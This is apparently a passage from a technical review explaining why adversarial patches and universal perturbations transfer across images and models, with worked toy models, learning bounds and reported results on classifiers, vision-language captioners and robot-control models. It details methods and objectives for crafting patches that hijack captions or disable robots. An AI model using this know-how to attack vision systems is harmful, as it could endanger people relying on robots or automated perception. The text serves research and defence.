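Pixels also saturate without any training photograph. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, made universal perturbations by feeding the network the perturbation alone and raising the activity of many layers at once. Here too, only the perturbation changed between steps. The pixels soon reached their limits, after which the paper calls further updates "futile". Mopuri and colleagues therefore halved every value whenever the share of saturated pixels nearly stopped growing. This kept the pattern but let the pixels change again, and it consistently produced better perturbations.

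When a patch's pixel values have settled at the limits of their range, those at the top have positive derivatives and those at the bottom have negative ones. A fully saturated patch of 42 × 42 pixels is a map of 5,292 signs, one for each color value, all computed for one photograph with the patch in one place. The patches that Karmon and colleagues tried to move had no limits on their pixel values. Each started from zero and changed at every step by a small multiple of the gradient, so the finished patch was a scaled sum of gradients from a single photograph. A new photograph has different gradients, and nothing in the method makes the old pattern fit them.

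Training on more photographs reduces this dependence but may not remove it. According to *IPG* (2025), a method for making patches to train defences, even a patch optimised on a whole dataset until it converges comes to depend on that dataset's images. *IPG* therefore keeps drawing new random batches of varying size.

### A constructed example

A small invented model makes the cost of fitting one image easier to see. Suppose that a patch has 100 pixels, each with a single value p between −1 and 1, and that it adds the following amount to the target's score:

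score = sum over the 100 pixels of p · (0.2 + v)

The score's derivative with respect to each pixel is 0.2 + v. The 0.2 is the same for all images. The v represents the influence of the surroundings and is +1 or −1, chosen at random for each pixel and each image, so the derivative is either 1.2 or −0.8. The score is linear in p for any given image, but this isn't a linear network of the kind discussed earlier, whose derivatives would be the same for every image.

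To fit image A, the optimiser sets each pixel to +1 where v is +1 and to −1 where v is −1. Each +1 pixel adds 1.2 to the score and each −1 pixel adds 0.8. With about 50 of each, the score is about 50 × 1.2 + 50 × 0.8 = 100.

On image B, the values of v are unrelated to the patch. A pixel at +1 now adds 0.2 on average and a pixel at −1 subtracts 0.2, so they cancel. The patch scores about 0, give or take 10 by chance. Sliding the patch one pixel sideways on image A has the same effect in this model, because each patch pixel is then paired with its neighbour's v. In a real network the derivatives of neighbouring pixels are partly related, so this result for small shifts may not hold there.

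The best universal patch sets every pixel to +1, because 0.2 is the only part of the derivative that is the same for every image. It scores about 20, again give or take 10. That is a fifth of what image A's patch scored on image A, but the score is positive on about 97% of images.

A patch fitted to 25 images falls in between. For each pixel, the optimiser adds 25 derivatives, which gives 5 plus the sum of 25 random values of v. If 14 or fewer of those values are −1, the total is positive and the pixel correctly goes to +1. If exactly 15 are, the total is zero and the pixel stays at 0. If 16 or more are, the total is negative and the pixel goes to −1. By the binomial formula, 78.8% of pixels end at +1, 9.7% at 0 and 11.5% at −1. On a new image the patch therefore scores 0.2 × (78.8 − 11.5), or about 13.

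The same calculation for other numbers of images shows the overfitting shrink:

| Images used to fit the patch | Average score on those images | Average score on a new image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 38 | 6 |
| 25 | 23 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | 19 |

The model also implies that a universal patch must be larger. If the original class leads the target by 50 points, a one-image patch that gains about 1 point per pixel needs about 50 pixels. A universal patch gains only 0.2 points per pixel on average, so it needs 250 pixels to gain an average of 50 points, and it would still fail on about half of all images. To succeed on about 98% of them, it needs about 470 pixels. Its average gain is then 94 points with a standard deviation of about 22, so the gain is still about 50 points on an image two standard deviations below the average.

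This agrees with Brown and colleagues' observation that universal patches need much more area, but a factor of five or nine in a made-up model shouldn't be taken as a prediction. Karmon and colleagues' universal patches made the classifier rank the target first almost as often as one-image patches of the same size did, but the one-image patches might have become much stronger if training had not stopped at 90% probability.

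### Few images, and pixels that don't simply add up

The model's result depends on the shared part of the derivative being small (0.2). If it were 1.5, every derivative would be positive on every image, and the patch fitted to image A would be the same as the universal patch. The first explanation therefore holds only if the image-specific part outweighs the shared part in real networks, but in several experiments a few images, or even none, were enough to find a pattern that transfers.

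Park and colleagues made perturbations from many altered copies of a single image, and these still transferred to other images, though less well than perturbations made from different images. In *AdvScene*, by contrast, varying one view of a book had almost no benefit in other scenes. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) cites a method that used only 64 images and changed the network's answer on more than 60% of ImageNet validation images. Mopuri and colleagues used no images at all, and their perturbations changed 30% to 86% of answers, depending on the network, compared with 8% to 13% for random noise of the same strength. All these are faint perturbations, but Lu and colleagues' patch, optimised on six frames, also worked on tasks it had not been fitted to.

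The other difficulty is that real networks don't add up the effects of separate pixels. Park and colleagues tested the additive idea that a perturbation fitted to two images is like two one-image perturbations at half strength. If so, training a fresh network on either kind should give similar accuracy, but accuracy was 57.1% with the two-image perturbations and 76.6% with the half-strength ones. They also found that some regions of universal perturbations had little effect alone, yet replacing them with copies of the strongest regions made the whole perturbation less effective. The weak regions must therefore have increased the effect of the others.

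Lu and colleagues traced a similar interaction inside the encoder that their patch attacks. One of its layers uses attention, which gives each position in the picture a weighted sum of values from all positions. The patch changes both the weights and the values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weight rises from 0.01 to 0.5 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 10. Changing only the value would add 0.09 to the output and changing only the weight would add 0.49, but changing both adds 4.99, of which 4.41 comes from the product of the two changes. In Lu and colleagues' measurements, this joint term was the largest part of their patch's effect, and it was small for a random patch. When they restored either the weights or the values to what they had been without the patch, most of the change outside the patch's own area disappeared. A model that adds up the separate effects of individual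 pixels has no such term, so it can't predict how far a patch fitted to a few images will transfer.

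## Second explanation: one image is too little training data

Trained models do somewhat better on their training examples than on new ones. This difference, called the generalisation gap, tends to be large when a model has many adjustable numbers and few examples to fit. The second explanation treats a patch trained on one image as an extreme case, in which the patch's pixels are the adjustable numbers, like a network's weights, and the image is the only training example. If so, the patch fails on new photographs because of ordinary overfitting, and it should fail steadily less often as it is trained on more photographs.

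Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, worked out this parallel for patches that hide people from object detectors, which are networks that locate and label the things in a picture. In patch training, the finished network becomes part of the input, along with the images. Both kinds of training minimise an average error over a limited sample, so Huang and colleagues apply a standard bound from learning theory to patches:

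error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((log c + log(1/σ)) / N)

Here N is the number of training examples, c measures how many different solutions the program could reach, and the inequality holds with probability 1 − σ. More examples or fewer possible solutions make the last term smaller.

### One image and 5,292 free values

Karmon and colleagues' 42 × 42 patches have 5,292 free values. When a patch is trained on one photograph at one position, those values only have to make the target's logit higher than all the others, and a vast number of patches do that.

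Huang and colleagues don't put numbers into the bound, but they can be worked out for this patch. If each of its 5,292 values can take 256 levels, there are 256^5,292 possible patches, so log c is 5,292 × ln 256, or about 29,345. For 95% confidence, log(1/σ) adds only 3. Let the error be the share of images on which the patch fails, which can't exceed 1. With one training image, the last term of the bound is about 171, so the bound doesn't rule out a patch that works on its training image and fails on all others. With the 100 images that Karmon and colleagues used for their universal patches, the term is still 17. It falls below 1 only with more than about 29,000 images, and reaches 0.1 at about 2.9 million.

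Yet those universal patches worked on most held-out images. The bound covers the worst case over all possible data, so it can't predict how many images a patch needs, and finding that number takes experiments.

### Success by number of training images

Most experiments that vary the number of training images are several years old and use universal perturbations instead of patches. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) trained a small network to produce such perturbations for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. With 50 training images, five from each class, the resulting perturbation fooled the classifier ResNet-101 on 17.1% of held-out images. The rate rose to 80.2% with 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set, and to 85.1% with all 50,000. ResNet-101 misclassifies about 6% of these images without any attack,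 so the perturbation trained on 50 images probably accounts for only about 11 points of the 17.1%.

Hayes and Danezis conclude that the number of images makes no significant difference. Their figures support that only at the upper end of the range, where they saw virtually no change between using 80% and 100% of the training set.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations for GoogLeNet from different numbers of ImageNet images. A perturbation computed from 500 images changed the network's prediction on more than 30% of the validation images, compared with 78.9% for one computed from 10,000. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the 500 images left out at least half of them.

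Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, compared 500 with 10,000 images on five classifiers. The plain method averages the gradient over a batch of 250 images and takes sign-based steps. Their own method combines many small batches before each step. The table shows the share of 50,000 held-out images on which the answer changed:

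| Network | Plain method, 500 images | Plain method, 10,000 images | Aggregated gradients, 500 images | Aggregated gradients, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.35% | 95.97% | 94.03% | 97.23% |
| VGG16 | 81.70% | 93.45% | 89.83% | 98.04% |
| VGG19 | 75.74% | 92.94% | 88.70% | 97.39% |
| GoogLeNet | 41.68% | 90.70% | 68.33% | 90.64% |
| ResNet152 | 23.44% | 90.75% | 52.12% | 93.16% |

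More images helped on every network, as the second explanation predicts, but by very different amounts. For AlexNet, 500 images were almost as good as 10,000. For ResNet152 under the plain method, using 10,000 images instead of 500 added 67 points. The perturbations had about the same number of free values in each case, so the numbers of values and images can't explain the difference between networks.

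Some of the gain may come from longer training rather than from the extra images. If the program kept its standard 20 passes over the data and batches of 250, it took 40 steps with 500 images and 800 with 10,000. Some of the 500-image perturbations may have needed more steps.

The method also matters a great deal. When Liu and colleagues ran Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method on 500 images, it changed GoogLeNet's answer on only 16.61% of held-out images, about half the rate originally reported. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) combined the faint noise with a slight, fixed distortion of pixel positions and exceeded 60% on GoogLeNet with 500 images. The combination reached about 80% with 1,000 images, while noise alone needed about 4,000. Results on GoogLeNet with 500 images have thus ranged from 17% to 68%.

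All these curves flatten. Liu and colleagues found that beyond a certain number, more images no longer improved either method.

### Recent results for patches

Newer evidence includes tests of actual patches. *IPG* trained 64 × 64 patches to hide objects from a YOLOv5 detector. With 250, 350, 450 and 550 images in each training batch, the detector missed 57.9%, 58.4%, 59.2% and 60.0% of objects on average. A single patch trained in the ordinary way on all 23,453 available images raised this to 66.9%. The miss rate rises gradually with more images, by about 0.7 points per 100 images at first and about 0.03 later.

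But the batch sizes understate how many images influenced each patch. The program makes 25 patches and starts each one from the previous patch, using newly drawn images, so earlier batches also influence later patches. Most of the patches' success also comes from covering objects. In a separate test, a patch of random noise made the detector miss 52.5% of objects, and the optimised patches made it miss 62.1%.

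Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Router*, found a wider gap on a harder task. They attacked models that describe pictures in words, using either a six-pixel border around the picture or four small squares in its corners. A single pattern had to make the model produce a different sentence for each kind of scene, and only an exact match counted. On driving scenes with five target sentences and 50 training images, the pattern for InternVL3 succeeded on every training image but only 61% of held-out ones. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the small training set.

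The amount of training data needed depends on the difficulty of the task. In another experiment, frames with two target sentences had success rates one or two points lower on held-out pictures than on training pictures, on all three models. With five targets, the gaps were 17 to 34 points.

Training on more photographs doesn't make a patch transfer to other models. In *T-SEA*'s version of the bound, each example is an image paired with a network, so a patch trained on one network has a sample of only one network, however many images it uses. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested patches on street photographs not used in training and compared them with a random patch. The patch made for the network PIDNet-L lowered that network's scene-labelling score from 0.8996 with the random patch to 0.7914, but the other networks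 did practically as well as with the random patch.

### What averaging removes

The link between more images and better transfer lies in the gradient. The constructed example split each pixel's derivative into a part that all images share and a part specific to one image. If these are g and vᵢ for image i, the average over N images is

g + (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

If the vᵢ are unrelated to each other, average zero over all images and have standard deviation s, the second term has a standard deviation of s/√N. The shared part stays the same size as N grows, while the image-specific part shrinks, to a tenth with 100 images. The pixel is likely to move in a generally useful direction once s/√N is well below g, which takes more than (s/g)² images. In the constructed example, s/g was 5, so 25 images made the two parts equal in size.

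This explains the shape of the curves. Halving the leftover part takes four times as many images, so early images add a lot and later ones little. The image-specific part may also be relatively smaller in AlexNet, which could explain why 500 images were nearly enough for AlexNet but not for ResNet152. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues did not measure its relative size.

Running the program for longer doesn't have the same effect as adding images. With 25 fixed images, every pass uses the same 25 values of vᵢ, so their average stays in the gradient however many steps follow. Drawing random batches from those images also adds noise, but this noise changes from step to step and tends to average out.

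The same arithmetic may explain why varying a single view helped so little across scenes in *AdvScene*. A rotated or brightened photograph keeps much of the original's vᵢ. If any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the leftover part never falls below s√ρ, however many copies the program makes. With ρ = 0.5, even unlimited copies shrink it only as much as two unrelated images would.

### Small and large batches

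Before each step, a program usually averages over a small batch of its images rather than all of them. Liu and colleagues examined the dilemma of choosing the batch size.

Small batches give unstable gradients, which is especially harmful when the program uses only their signs. Suppose the derivative for one pixel is −0.01 on one batch and 1.00 on the next. The sum is 0.99, so the pixel should rise. But a program that takes a step after each batch moves the pixel down one unit and then up one unit, back to where it started. Over many steps, this cancellation removes much of the useful signal, and the perturbation can end up weak even though the program had plenty of images.

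Large batches avoid most of this cancellation, but Liu and colleagues argue that they can produce patterns that work less well on new images. In ordinary network training, large batches tend to lead to sharp optima, where the error is low but rises steeply if anything changes. The random variation between small batches helps training escape them. A new image shifts the error surface slightly, so a pattern in a sharp optimum loses much of its effect, unlike one in a flat optimum. In their tests, increasing the batch size improved the perturbations up to a point, but very large batches made them worse.

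To fix this, Liu and colleagues draw many small batches from a large one, typically 10 images from 250, and take trial steps on a temporary copy of the perturbation. They add up the raw gradients from all the trial steps, then use the sign of the total to update the real perturbation. In the example above, the sum of 0.99 would move the pixel up. When they kept the result of the trial steps instead of summing the gradients, the perturbations were clearly weaker, so the extra computation alone did not produce the gain.

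Hayes and Danezis, by contrast, saw no significant difference between batches of 16 and 128. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' result, because Hayes and Danezis updated the weights of a generating network instead of taking sign steps on pixels, so the cancellation would not happen in the same way.

*T-SEA* describes another way that training can stop too early. The older patch method it builds on cuts the step size when the error stops falling. Huang and colleagues noticed that the error sometimes levels off only temporarily, but the method still cuts the step size so sharply that the patch improves little afterward. They changed the rule so that the step size falls more gradually.

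The idea of flat optima has some experimental support. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) found that adversarial images in flat regions transferred better, though the paper notes that theory linking the two is still lacking. When a patch is trained on one image at a fixed position, nothing varies between batches, so the patch may be especially likely to settle in a sharp optimum. This would fit its failure after a one-pixel shift, but neither paper measured the sharpness of patches.

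### Do more free values mean more overfitting?

If a patch is like a model, then a patch with more free values should overfit more. Li and colleagues' comparison of frames and corner squares offers a test, because the frame has 7,056 pixels and the four squares together have 1,600. These are the success rates with five target sentences:

| Model | Frame, training images | Frame, held-out images | Corners, training images | Corners, held-out images |
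|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 97% | 63% | 67% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90% | 66% | 63% | 45% |
| InternVL3 | 97% | 80% | 92% | 82% |

The performance gap between training and held-out images was smaller for the corners than for the frame on all three models, as the second explanation predicts. But the frame still worked better on held-out images for two of the models, and the two patterns performed almost equally on the third. The corners, which are the smaller pattern, overfitted less mainly because they couldn't fit their training images well.

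Larger patches helped even more in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which trained patches on one robot-control model and tested them on another. The robot still succeeded in 79.75% of its tasks when the patch covered 3% of the camera image, but in 61.50% at 5%, 39.00% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. Larger patches also hide more of the scene, which may explain part of the drop, but there is no sign that the extra free values made the patches transfer worse.

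Restricting a patch during training works better than making it smaller. Huang and colleagues trained 300 × 300 patches, with 270,000 free values, on only 614 photographs of people. They used three standard methods to reduce overfitting. The first varies the photographs by cropping, rotating and recolouring them slightly. The second randomly rescales the output of some of the detector's layers, which imitates training on several detectors. The third, called cutout, usually covers a random square of the patch with grey before pasting it, so that its effect can't depend on any one area.

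They scored the patches by how well a detector still found people in 288 held-out photographs. A score of 100 means the detector did as well as it did without a patch. On YOLOv5, a random-noise patch scored 81.79 and the starting method scored 13.39. Cutout alone lowered the score to 6.80, and rescaling the layers alone lowered it to 12.54. Varying the photographs alone weakened the patch, raising the score to 18.47, but all three methods together lowered it to 1.37. Across seven other detectors, the three methods together lowered the average score from 48.25 to 19.59, and each method also lowered it on its own.

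The size of these gains is somewhat uncertain. *T-SEA* labels its starting point as an improved version of the older method, but reports identical figures for both. Some of the gains may therefore come from changes to the training schedule.

The bound also assumes that new images come from the same source as the training images. When Huang and colleagues tested their best YOLOv5 patch on people from COCO, a more varied collection, the score rose from 1.37 to 37.28. On security-camera footage it was 38.71, slightly worse for the attacker than the older method's 38.07. Universal perturbations seem less sensitive to the source of the images, since Zhang, Benz and colleagues got almost the same results from four different collections.

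A patch can also fail on new images because the optimisation failed on the training images. Li and colleagues usually optimise their patterns on the rescaled pixel values that the network receives. When they worked directly on values between 0 and 1, the frame for Qwen2.5-VL with five targets succeeded on 2% of training images and on no held-out ones. More images would not have helped, because the optimisation had not fitted the existing ones. Distinguishing this kind of failure from overfitting requires the success rate on the training images.

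### When a few images are enough

If one image is too little training data, patches should improve gradually as images are added, and the measured curves broadly agree. There is little evidence between one image and 50, where a patch would start to become universal. Aichberger and colleagues found a jump between one training screenshot and 12, but this doesn't rule out a gradual improvement, because their all-or-nothing scoring could hide one.

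A harder problem for this explanation is that a few images are sometimes enough. Liu and colleagues trained universal perturbations on 500 images. For 224 × 224 images, a perturbation has 150,528 free values, or about 300 per training image, yet the one for AlexNet changed the model's answer on more than 90% of held-out images. Lu and colleagues needed only six frames to train their patch. The bound in *T-SEA* is consistent with these successes but doesn't predict them.

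Some methods need few images because they don't fit pixels to images one by one. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes one that uses a few images to find the directions in which a small change to the input most alters a network's internal features, then uses one of them as the perturbation. Liu and colleagues list success rates of 52% on VGG16 and 60% on VGG19 for this method, well below the best methods but far above random noise.

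To explain why so little data can be enough, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesise that the changes that fool a network on different images lie mostly within a small set of shared directions, perhaps a hundred or so out of many thousands. If so, most of the values in a perturbation would not have to be learned independently, and a few hundred images could be enough to find a direction that works on most photographs. The number of images needed would then depend less on the size of the pattern than on how much the network's responses to different images have in common.

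## Third explanation: patches that transfer use responses shared by all images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suppose that a few directions fool a network on most photographs. If so, an optimiser might find one of them from very little data. The third explanation builds on this idea by proposing that some patterns produce the same response in a network whatever else is in the picture, and that a patch transfers across images when the optimiser finds one. A patch trained on one image usually misses these patterns because many others also satisfy its objective, and most of those work only on the training photograph. On this view, what the optimiser maximises matters more than how many images it has.

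By the (s/g)² rule, averaging over six images is enough if the image-specific part of a pixel's derivative (s) is less than about 2.4 times the part that all images share (g). The second explanation doesn't specify the ratio s/g, whereas under the third it depends on the network and the objective, and is small for some objectives.

### Six frames from one robot task

The main evidence is the robot patch of Lu and colleagues. FastWAM, the model they attacked, is a world action model, which learns to predict how a scene will change as well as what the robot should do next. Its camera pictures first pass through an encoder, a network that compresses them into a small grid of numbers. Several robot-control models reuse the same public encoder, and the attack needs only that encoder. The optimiser looked for

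p = argmax over p of the average, over six frames x, of |E(x′) − E(x)|

Here E(x) is the encoder's output for the clean frame, E(x′) is its output for the patched frame, and the bars stand for the absolute difference between the two, averaged over every number in the output. The formula rewards any large change in the encoder's output and contains no target class or robot action.

The six frames came from six demonstrations of one task, each at a different moment. Each frame is 448 pixels wide and 224 high and shows two camera views side by side, with the 81 × 81 patch in the upper left corner of the external view. Lu and colleagues froze the patch and tested it on all 40 tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, with 50 trials of each, so FastWAM's fall from 97.65% to zero includes 39 tasks that played no part in making the patch. A second patch, made the same way from one task of the RoboTwin benchmark,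 cut success on that benchmark's 50 tasks from 90.86% to 0%, while the control left it at 79.20%. On a real robot arm that had to put a banana in a bowl, success fell from 92% to 0% over 50 trials.

The patches also worked on other models. With the LIBERO patch in view, two versions of the DreamWAM model succeeded in 1.45% and 1.00% of trials, compared with 84.55% and 86.10% with the control. The RoboTwin patch cut the success rate of another model, Motus, to 10.60%, from 82.40% with the control. Although these models choose their actions in different ways, the attack works on all of them because they build on public encoders.

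Patches made for a different family of robot models did much worse. Lu and colleagues used two existing attacks on vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and instructions directly into movements, to train patches of the same area. One of the attacks came from *When Robots Obey the Patch*. FastWAM still succeeded in 76.55% and 75.85% of trials, only about five points below the control. Those patches differ from the successful one in both encoder and objective, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered, but it does show that a patch trained to transfer across robot tasks need not disturb every network that sees those tasks.

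A small increase in patch size made the attack far more effective. FastWAM succeeded in 65.60% of trials with a patch covering 3.35% of the input, but in 3.85% with one covering 3.96%. Over the same range, success with the control fell only from 90.80% to 89.25%, so covering slightly more of the picture can't account for the drop. The optimised pattern seems to need a minimum area before it affects the encoder enough to ruin the robot's movements.

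### How the patch reaches the rest of the picture

A patch in one corner can disturb a whole scene only if the network spreads the disturbance beyond that corner. In this encoder, most of the spread happens in a single attention layer, which operates on a grid of 14 × 28 cells. Lu and colleagues measured the share of the squared change that lay outside the cells the patch covers. It was 0.7% just before the attention layer, 70.8% just after it, and 79.4% in the encoder's final output. For the random patch, the shares were 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.3%.

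The layer spreads the change through the joint shift in attention weights and values described under the first explanation. Restoring either the weights or the values also removed about two thirds of the change in the robot's actions. Doing so had almost no effect with the random patch, which hardly acted through attention.

The patch shifts all the distant cells by nearly the same vector. The objective favours this because it adds up changes over the whole output. The patch covers 36 of the 392 cells, so a shift copied to the other 356 adds about ten times as much to the objective as an equally large shift in the 36 alone. An objective that only required flipping one class score would favour such a pattern much less.

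Lu and colleagues also tested whether the surroundings matter. An attention layer computes its weights by matching a query from each cell against a key from every other cell. The researchers replaced the keys and values under the patch with averages from the source task, kept everything else from a new image, and recomputed the layer. The result closely matched the real patch's effect in direction and size. This suggests that the part of the computation that the patch controls is almost the same from scene to scene. One likely reason is that the patch is 81 pixels wide, so the cells in its interior respond mostly to patch pixels.

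### The same change in every scene

To check whether the effect repeats across tasks, Lu and colleagues recorded how the patch changed the encoder's output at 48 moments, 12 from the source task and 36 from other tasks. They averaged the 12 source-task changes into a template and compared it with the other 36 changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction. The comparisons leave out the cells under the patch.

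| Measure | Optimised patch | Random-patch control |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the change between tasks | 0.971 | 0.603 |
| Cosine similarity between the template and the change in a held-out scene | 0.981 | 0.716 |
| Share of the change that the template misses | 0.206 | 0.809 |

The encoder's outputs for clean frames had a similarity of only 0.371 between tasks, far lower than the similarity of the changes the patch made to them. The control had a similarity as high as 0.603 because a random patch also puts the same pixels in the same place each time, so its effect is partly repeatable, though tiny away from the patch.

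The robot's movements also repeat. In FastWAM, the patch pushes commands downward, weakens lifting and opens the gripper. Lu and colleagues modeled each patched command as a mixture of the clean command and one fixed target. Fitted to 1,500 pairs of clean and patched commands, this model explained 78.2% of the variation. The objective does not specify a direction of movement. Depending on the moment, the same push can prevent a lift or make the robot drop what it is holding.

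The similarity appears early in training. Lu and colleagues ran the optimisation from three random starting patches. Within 25 of the 500 steps, agreement between the template and held-out scenes had reached at least 0.964 in every run, while the change on the source frames was only about 12% of its final size. The effective rank of the 48 changes, which is 1 if they all share one direction and 48 if they spread equally over 48 unrelated ones, had fallen below 1.39. The remaining steps mostly made the change larger, on held-out scenes as well as on the source task.

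This stability is in the network's representation, not in the patch's pixels. Each run has its own template, recalculated at each checkpoint, so high agreement means that one patch affects different scenes in a similar way. The three runs may still have produced different patches, or pushed the encoder in different directions. The pixels may also have kept changing, because a patch's colours can change for hundreds of steps while its effect keeps the same direction and grows.

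### Patterns that override the photograph

An older line of work builds the shared response into the objective. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, looked for a faint perturbation δ with the property that

f(δ + x) ≈ f(δ) for every image x

where f gives the network's output. Whatever photograph lies underneath, the network should respond as if it had received the perturbation alone. Their program maximises the cosine similarity between the two sides, with no pixel changing by more than 10 of 255 steps. For VGG19 it found a pattern that the network labels "common iguana" with 100% confidence by itself. With the pattern added, VGG19 also gave that label to 92.93% of 10,000 held-out photographs from all 1,000 classes.

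The results depended heavily on the choice of objective. Ye and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with two other measures of how alike the outputs are, using the same network. With ordinary distance between the outputs, the network assigned the pattern's own class to 30.40% of photographs. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, the figure was 9.24%. This is the clearest support for the third explanation, because all the objectives used the same images, so the number of images can't explain the differences between them.

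The pattern also works after the network is retrained for a different task. Ye and colleagues froze VGG19's convolutional layers and retrained only its last part to classify the small CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. The pattern they had made for the original network caused the retrained one to classify 99.99% of those images as "frog". This resembles the robot results, where one patch disturbed several models built on public encoders.

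However, the experiments only partly support the claim in the paper's introduction that the program can calculate a dominant pattern from "any unlabeled image". Every pattern came from a large collection. The smallest held 4,000 computer-generated pictures, and the others held 40,000 and 118,287 photographs. The claim is fair about the kind of image, because patterns from an unrelated photograph collection were about as good as those from ImageNet. The generated pictures, which covered only four classes, worked less well, and the share of photographs that VGG19 assigned to the pattern's own class fell from 92.93% to 55.27%.

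A perturbation can also transfer without dominating in this sense. On VGG19, the original universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the network's answer for 77.8% of images, but Ye and colleagues found that the most common answer was given for only 15.67% of images. The shared part of the network's response may then be a direction away from correct answers, which counting the predicted classes would not reveal.

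### Long feature vectors

*Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a different kind of shared response, this time to actual patches on image classifiers. The paper studied convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layer outputs a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image. The network computes every class score from the average of these vectors. Yu and colleagues placed universal patches covering 5% of the image at random positions and found that the vectors there became far longer than the rest.

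They explain this with the average. A small patch changes mainly the vectors near it, so those few vectors have to outvote all the others, and they can do that only by being long. Under some simplifying assumptions, the patch succeeds only if

√2 × (average length of the change) > average length of the clean vectors

with both averages taken over the whole grid. The factor √2 is the most that a change can gain by pointing towards the target class and away from the original one, when the weights for the two classes are at right angles. Suppose the grid has 7 × 7 = 49 cells and the patch changes 9 of them equally. Each change must then be at least 49 / (9 × √2), or about 3.9, times as long as an average clean vector.

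The effect of a real patch weakens with distance. Yu and colleagues calculated from the spread measured in ResNet-50 that the longest change should be at least 2.2 times the average clean length, and this held for 99.2% of test images. The ratio grew with depth, from 1.05 in an early stage of the network to 3.39 in the final grid.

ResNet-50 has no attention layer to carry the disturbance across the image, so the change stays near the patch and dominates the result through its large magnitude. In the robot case, FastWAM's encoder copies the change to nearly every cell. In both cases, the patch's contribution hardly depends on the photograph. Yu and colleagues assume this for universal patches, citing a 2020 finding by Zhang and colleagues that photographs act like noise to a universal perturbation.

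But long vectors can't explain why some patches transfer and others don't. The argument about the average applies to any small patch that outweighs the rest of the picture, including one that works on only one photograph. Yu and colleagues ran a related test using a defence that shortens any vector longer than the grid's average. Under a universal patch, the defence raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.3% to 58.3%. They then trained patches against the defended network, each on a single image and to work anywhere in that image. The network still classified 50.6% of images correctly. They note that their assumptions about universal patches don't hold here, and they don't explain the result. The simplest explanation is that one-image patches also depend on long vectors, but differ from universal patches in what makes those vectors long.

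### Few images, one class, or none

If the objective matters more than the data, a good objective should work with very few images. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021), Zhang, Benz and colleagues trained faint universal perturbations to push the logits of the perturbed image away from those of the clean one, again measured by cosine similarity. With 64 training images, the perturbation changed VGG16's answers on 96.0% of ImageNet validation photographs, and with 32 it changed 93.5%. Earlier methods using 49 to 64 images changed between 52.0% and 72.8% on the same network.

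The objective explains only part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues attribute the earlier failures mainly to overfitting to the few images (the second explanation), and they countered it by rotating, cropping and flipping their images so heavily that the main object was often unrecognisable. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) also gives reason for some caution. It moved the objective from the logits to the layer before them. On 32 images with similar variations, the two objectives gave almost the same results across six networks, 87.9% to 97.2% for the new one and 87.2% to 96.5% for the old. With the full set of training images, the gap on the vision transformer DeiT-B was much wider, 85.58% for the new objective against 69.25% for the old.

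*FG-UAP* also suggests why shared responses exist. Late in training, a classifier's internal features for images of one class shrink towards the class average, an effect called neural collapse. Once images differ very little inside the network, one perturbation can move them all. This may well be true of classifiers, but it can't be the full explanation, because the robot models' encoder compresses images and has no classes to collapse to.

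The objective of Zhang and colleagues only pushes images away from their original answers, yet with the perturbation added, VGG16 labelled 90.1% of all photographs "brain coral". The logits for the perturbation alone ranked the classes in almost the same order as the average logits for perturbed photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had guessed that such favoured classes occupy large regions of the space of all images. When Zhang and colleagues tested this with random noise, 42.7% of answers changed, but only 0.1% of images became "brain coral". The class therefore doesn't fill most of the space, and the perturbation itself must supply the response.

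The training images affect which shared response a perturbation triggers, according to Zhang and colleagues' supplementary material. They trained perturbations on photographs of a single class, a limitation similar to training on six frames from one task. A perturbation trained only on quilts changed 91.8% of VGG16's answers and 77.6% of ResNet152's, compared with 97.4% and 90.2% for training on all classes. The most common resulting label was "candle" for quilts, "brain coral" for plates of carbonara and "peacock" for accordions, and repeated runs usually gave the same label. A network therefore seems to have many shared responses.

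Natural photographs aren't strictly necessary for training either. Zhang and colleagues trained on artificial pictures made of jigsaw-like blocks, and the perturbations changed an average of 84.1% of answers across five networks. Real photographs gave about 94% and plain single-colour pictures only 62.1%, so varied backgrounds still helped. Mopuri and colleagues trained without any images, though they used 1,000 photographs from an unrelated collection for validation. Their perturbations changed an average of 45.13% of answers on networks other than the one they attacked. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reached an average of 70.1% on other networks.

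The simplest example involves no optimisation. Zhang and colleagues added a faint checkerboard of 2 × 2 pixel squares to ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by up to a tenth of its range. The average accuracy of eight networks fell to 25.3%, compared with 67.3% under random noise of the same strength. Most networks classify the checkerboard by itself as "window screen", and photographs of that class contain such grids.

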